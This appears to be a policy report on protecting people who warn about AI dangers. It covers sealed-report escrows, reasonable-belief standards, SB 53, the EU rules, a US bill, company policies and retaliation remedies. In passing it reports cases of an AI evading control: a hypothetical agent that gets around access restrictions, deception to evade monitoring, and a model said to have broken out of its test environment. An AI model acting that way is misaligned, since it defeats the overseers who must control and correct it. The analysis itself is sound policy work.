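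In an earlier example, two engineers shared a suspicion, but each had reason to speak only if they were at least 60% sure that the other would. With an escrow, an engineer loses nothing if their report isn't matched and can expect to gain if it is. Both should therefore submit a report, even if each thinks the other probably won't.

An escrow also keeps the reports independent. When people speak in public one after another, later speakers may join in only because speaking has become safe. When two people submit sealed reports, neither knows about the other's, so matching reports are better evidence. They can still be wrong if both people misread the same log.

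The evidence for escrows is mostly theoretical, and their main weakness is that they withhold any report without a match. The table shows possible results if 20% of the people who notice a danger would report it openly, while 60% would submit a sealed report. These shares are invented, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently.

| People who noticed the danger | Chance that at least one reports openly | Chance that an escrow releases a match |
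|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 65% |
| 5 | 67% | 91% |

In this example, an escrow helps when at least three people have noticed the danger and does harm when only one has. It would suit a concern that many employees share, such as that the company is rushing its safety tests. It would be a poor choice for the only engineer who has read a suspicious log, because the report might stay sealed while the agent kept working for customers.

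A danger may get worse while the first report waits for a second, even if several people have noticed it. An escrow could reduce this problem by letting people release their reports at any time, or by setting a date after which the intermediary asks them whether to send their report on alone. Anyone whose report went out alone would face the same risk as others who speak first, but would have a dated record of having noticed the danger and tried to report it.

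## Rules that protect mistaken warners in AI

A dismissed warner can take an employer to court only if a law protects them. The main whistleblower rules for AI protect people whose warnings prove wrong, if they had good reason to believe them. California's rules took effect in January 2026 and the European Union's in August 2026, while a similar bill in the US Congress has not passed. The rules have larger gaps in which dangers they cover, who may report them and to whom. They also protect people much more against dismissal than against the loss of reputation that follows a false alarm.

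### What counts as a reasonable belief

A reasonable-belief standard requires that the warner sincerely believed what they reported and that a reasonable person in their position could have believed it too. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes that reasonable person as someone with similar expertise in equivalent circumstances. Later discoveries should not matter, and a California law about leaving unsafe workplaces in an emergency, reproduced by Counsel Stack, explicitly refers to "the circumstances known to the employee at the time".

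Suppose the engineer with the suspicious log reruns the job ten times in a copy of the system. In four runs, the system refuses the agent access, and the agent then uses the old script. The engineer reports that the agent is getting around its restrictions. A month later, another team finds that a software update had been switching accounts in those four runs. The warning was wrong, but it passes the test because another engineer with the same ten results could have drawn the same conclusion.

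Suppose a colleague reads a conversation in which a user asked the model for a story about an AI that escapes, and reports that the model is planning to escape. The colleague may be sincere, but a rule that protects reasonable mistakes would not cover this warning, because someone with similar expertise would have noticed the user's request.

Some rules require only sincerity, usually called *good faith*. Illinois protects employees who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI. The colleague might keep their protection under that rule. But insincerity is hard to prove, and in the Hamburg experiment employees invented claims when every report earned protection. Requiring reasonable grounds gives a court some evidence to examine.

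Neither version requires the warner to be certain. But an engineer who puts the chance of evasion at 5% doesn't believe that the agent was evading anything, so a law that protects only people who believe someone broke a rule may not cover the engineer. A law that protects people who believe there is a danger is more likely to, because a 5% chance of something terrible can itself be a danger.

### Three laws compared

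California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2, 2026 it has also covered the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In the U.S. Congress, six senators from both parties introduced a bill called the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025.

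The table draws on the US bill, the Directive, Koivula and Koch's guide to the Directive, and FindLaw's text of SB 53.

| | SB 53 | EU Directive with the AI Act | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Proposed |
| What the warner needs | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when reported | Reasonable belief |
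| What the warning must concern | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | A breach of EU law | A breach of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers | Current and former employees and contractors |
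| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague able to investigate | The organization, a public authority or, in some urgent cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague able to act |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the definitions at FindLaw, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The AI model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

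SB 53 sets a minimum for the harm but not for its probability. It covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of that much harm, so a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people might qualify, while a 100% chance of killing 49 would not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that a threshold this hard to calculate could discourage people from reporting. Someone who doubts their estimate also has to guess whether a court would consider the risk material.

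The engineer's log fits the part about evading control, but reading one forbidden database is far less serious than killing 50 people. The engineer would have to argue that the same tendency could cause a catastrophe elsewhere. An engineer who maintains data jobs might also not be "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the relevant risks, though someone on the safety team would be. An earlier draft of SB 53 also covered contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

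Employees outside this group can still report violations of the law, including SB 53 itself, which requires developers to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. One such incident is an AI model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. This counts even if nobody is hurt, provided that it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. California law would protect the engineer for telling the authorities if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company had failed to report such an incident.

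In the EU, the obstacle is more often that the company may not have broken any rule. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes amendments in July 2026 that postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems. A company can hardly breach an obligation that doesn't apply yet, so the delay probably narrows what employees can report for now.

People who work with AI providers can send reports through an online tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The tool opened before the Directive covered the AI Act, and until it did, users relied mainly on confidentiality, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains. Users can receive updates and answer questions anonymously, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. This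 removes one of the usual drawbacks of an anonymous report. Staff of American companies can also use the tool, but AIWI advises consulting a lawyer first.

The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's page tracking the bill. In June 2026, Sayidali and colleagues report, two of its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and a draft called the Great American AI Act contains its own version. By late September, talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce one before the election.

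### Dangerous but legal

Someone can be right about a danger and still have no protection because nobody broke the law. LawAI gives the hypothetical example of a company that releases an AI model even though safety tests showed that, with a little manipulation, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. If the release breaks no law, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect an employee who alerts the government.

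SB 53 fills that gap for bioweapons, at least for the employees it covers. The gap remains for an AI model that gives equally good advice about conventional explosives, because explosives are not on the law's list. It also remains for cyberattacks that a human directs, however large.

Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether an employee who had foreseen this and told a government body would have been protected, since the federal law that covers "substantial and specific" dangers applies only to government workers.

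The gap may be narrower in Europe. The AI Act addresses systemic risks from general-purpose AI models, so a company that ignores such a risk may be breaking the law, and an employee could report the breach.

The US bill would cover dangers that break no law, but it protects only reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The paper recommends deleting the phrase.

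This wording is especially bad for early warnings. When the engineer first reports the log, nobody has had a chance to respond, so on a literal reading no failure has happened yet for the engineer to report. An engineer who waits until the company has plainly mishandled the problem would have a stronger legal claim, but the warning would come later. The bill sets a lower bar for theft, where the employee need only reasonably believe that a security lapse "could potentially allow" someone to acquire a state-of-the-art system.

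### What companies promise

A company can protect reports that the law does not. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their whistleblowing policies. It asked whether each policy explicitly covers people who have reasonable cause for a concern or raise it in good faith, "rather than requiring certainty". OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered yes. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer the survey's whistleblowing section.

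The four companies differed more on other questions.

| Company | Covers credible safety concerns that may break no specific policy | Protects reports to outsiders | What the policy details about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, under all listed conditions | Discipline for people who retaliate |
| xAI | No, only violations of law | Only reports to a regulator | Nothing specific |
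| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, under all listed conditions | Discipline, and a procedure for investigating complaints |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, under all listed conditions | Discipline, and a procedure for investigating complaints |

The agreement on good faith is encouraging, but the question combined good faith with reasonable cause, so a yes doesn't show whether a company would protect a sincere but careless warner. xAI's promise applies only to suspected violations of law, so it doesn't protect an employee worried about a danger that breaks no law. None of the four companies said its policy specifies remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. The companies were also describing their own rules, so their answers don't show what happened to anyone who raised a false alarm.

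OpenAI has published the most detailed policy, a revised Raising Concerns Policy announced on January 12 (OpenAI, 2026). It forbids retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. Employees can also raise concerns anonymously through a 24-hour hotline. They may not reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compared the new 13-page policy with the three-page 2024 version. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AI safety concerns now have their own category, and subject experts review them. OpenAI had reported no specific response deadlines in the 2025 questionnaire, but it now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days.

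The policy also appears to let every employee use the anonymous channel for safety concerns, so the engineer would not first have to work out whether SB 53 covers them. However, AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, and no way for an employee to appeal the outcome. It also found nothing that makes the promise not to retaliate legally binding beyond what the law already requires. Contracts at American technology companies usually let the employer dismiss staff at will, so an employee who relies only on a policy may be unable to enforce it.

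At the time of the questionnaire, Anthropic had a private policy and said it expected to share more. It has since published a policy for reporting failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. As of January 2026, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta among the companies that had not published a whistleblowing policy.

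SB 53 sets inconsistent standards for internal reports. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger, but it forbids retaliation only against those with reasonable cause for the belief. As LawAI points out, someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under this part of the law. A company could fix this by promising to protect everyone entitled to use the channel.

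### Testing a worry with outside experts

An employee who is unsure whether a concern is serious may want an expert's opinion before reporting it. But asking a colleague can start rumors, and showing the evidence to an outsider can break a confidentiality agreement. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people in this position.

An employee sends AIWI a question through an anonymous form, without including confidential information. AIWI and the employee then choose independent experts together. AIWI puts the question to the experts in confidence and passes on their answers through an encrypted tool. The employee can stop there. If they are still worried, AIWI helps them find a legal organization that can keep their conversations privileged, and where the law permits, it can introduce the experts to that organization.

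The engineer could ask, for example, how often scheduling scripts switch accounts after a failed login. If the expert replied that this was very unusual, and that answer was four times as likely if the agent was evading the restriction as if the script had a bug, the probability of evasion would rise from 5% to 17%. If the expert had instead seen the same bug at several companies, the engineer might drop the matter without anyone at work knowing.

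An expert's answer could also help the engineer defend a mistaken report later. The legal test depends on what someone with similar expertise could have believed, and an independent expert's agreement with the concern would be good evidence of that.

The service works better for general questions than for specific ones. The engineer may not be free to disclose the exact instructions, the company's permissions or the order of events. An expert who answers a simplified question may then give reassurance that the full record would not support. Consulting the expert also delays any report.

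### Protecting people who test from outside

Independent evaluators often see an AI model before its release, but whistleblower laws tend not to cover them. SB 53 doesn't protect the staff of organizations that evaluate models. The US bill covers a company's contractors, but Gitau and colleagues explain that evaluators often work through unpaid partnerships and have a contract only with their own organization. An evaluator who saw a company selectively report test results might therefore have no protection against that company.

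Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone given access by a company, under a written agreement, to a non-public AI system or related safety information. The ban on retaliation would apply to any organization that can influence the person's work through a contract, so it could cover a company that cut off an evaluator's access in revenge, even though the company never employed them.

Financial law offers a precedent. After the Enron scandal, Congress protected employees of public companies who reported fraud against shareholders. The Department of Labor read the law narrowly and dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covered employees of contractors.

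The proposal would not help an academic who tests a public AI model through an ordinary account, because that person has no special access to lose. The company could still suspend the account or threaten to sue over a breach of its terms of use. A promise not to do either to people who test in good faith would help them more. To protect mistaken testers, the promise would have to cover anyone who worked carefully and reported the problem responsibly, even if the company disagreed that the flaw was real.

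### Proving retaliation

Whistleblower laws make retaliation easier to prove than an ordinary legal claim. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the employer's action. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. A judge can block the action while the case continues, and must consider whether the action would scare other employees out of speaking up.

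A company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone who raises a warning, and an outsider may not be able to tell whether that reason is genuine. Gitau and colleagues suggest that the US bill should presume retaliation if an employer acts within 90 days of a report, unless the employer can show otherwise. That would help someone fired a week after reporting, but it would do less for an engineer who raises a false alarm in March and receives a poor annual review in December.

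An employer may also argue that a safety researcher who reported a danger was only doing their job, not blowing the whistle. Ganz and Koch recommend explicitly protecting such reports. None of the three laws specifically lists independent evaluators among the people an employee may tell, so the laws might not have helped the researchers who said OpenAI dismissed them in 2026 over their contacts with outside safety organizations.

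Winning a retaliation case may not undo the harm to the employee. California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53 treats a developer as large. Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum of 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be $5 million for a company with $500 million in revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, which could deter retaliation more than the fine does.

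The US bill would give an employee who wins their case double their lost pay, but it doesn't mention equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court left out the equity, doubling the rest would produce about $480,000 to $620,000 for a year out of work, roughly what the engineer lost. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably allow people to recover lost equity but want the law to make this clear. Employees on work visas have a more urgent problem, because if they lose their job they can also lose the right to stay in the country while they fight the case.

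### Penalties the law hardly reaches

Being passed over for promotion after a false alarm may count as retaliation, since the US bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of someone's employment. Such retaliation would be hard to prove, because a promotion depends on many judgments and the company rarely has to explain why it chose someone else. The manager may not even think of the decision as retaliation. In the reputation models, a listener who thinks less of a mistaken warner is drawing an honest conclusion about the warner's ability.

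Ridicule and lost trust are harder for the law to prevent. A court can order a company to rehire an engineer, but it can't make colleagues take the engineer's next report seriously. A reasonable-belief standard could still help indirectly if managers adopted it themselves and told staff when a mistaken report had been reasonable.

In the payoff model's earlier example, a 20% chance of retaliation put the warning threshold at 70%. A law that ended all retaliation would lower it only to 50%, because the loss from a false alarm would still equal the gain from a correct warning, at 4 units each. For a warning to be worthwhile at a 5% suspicion, the loss from a false alarm would also have to fall to about 0.2 units.
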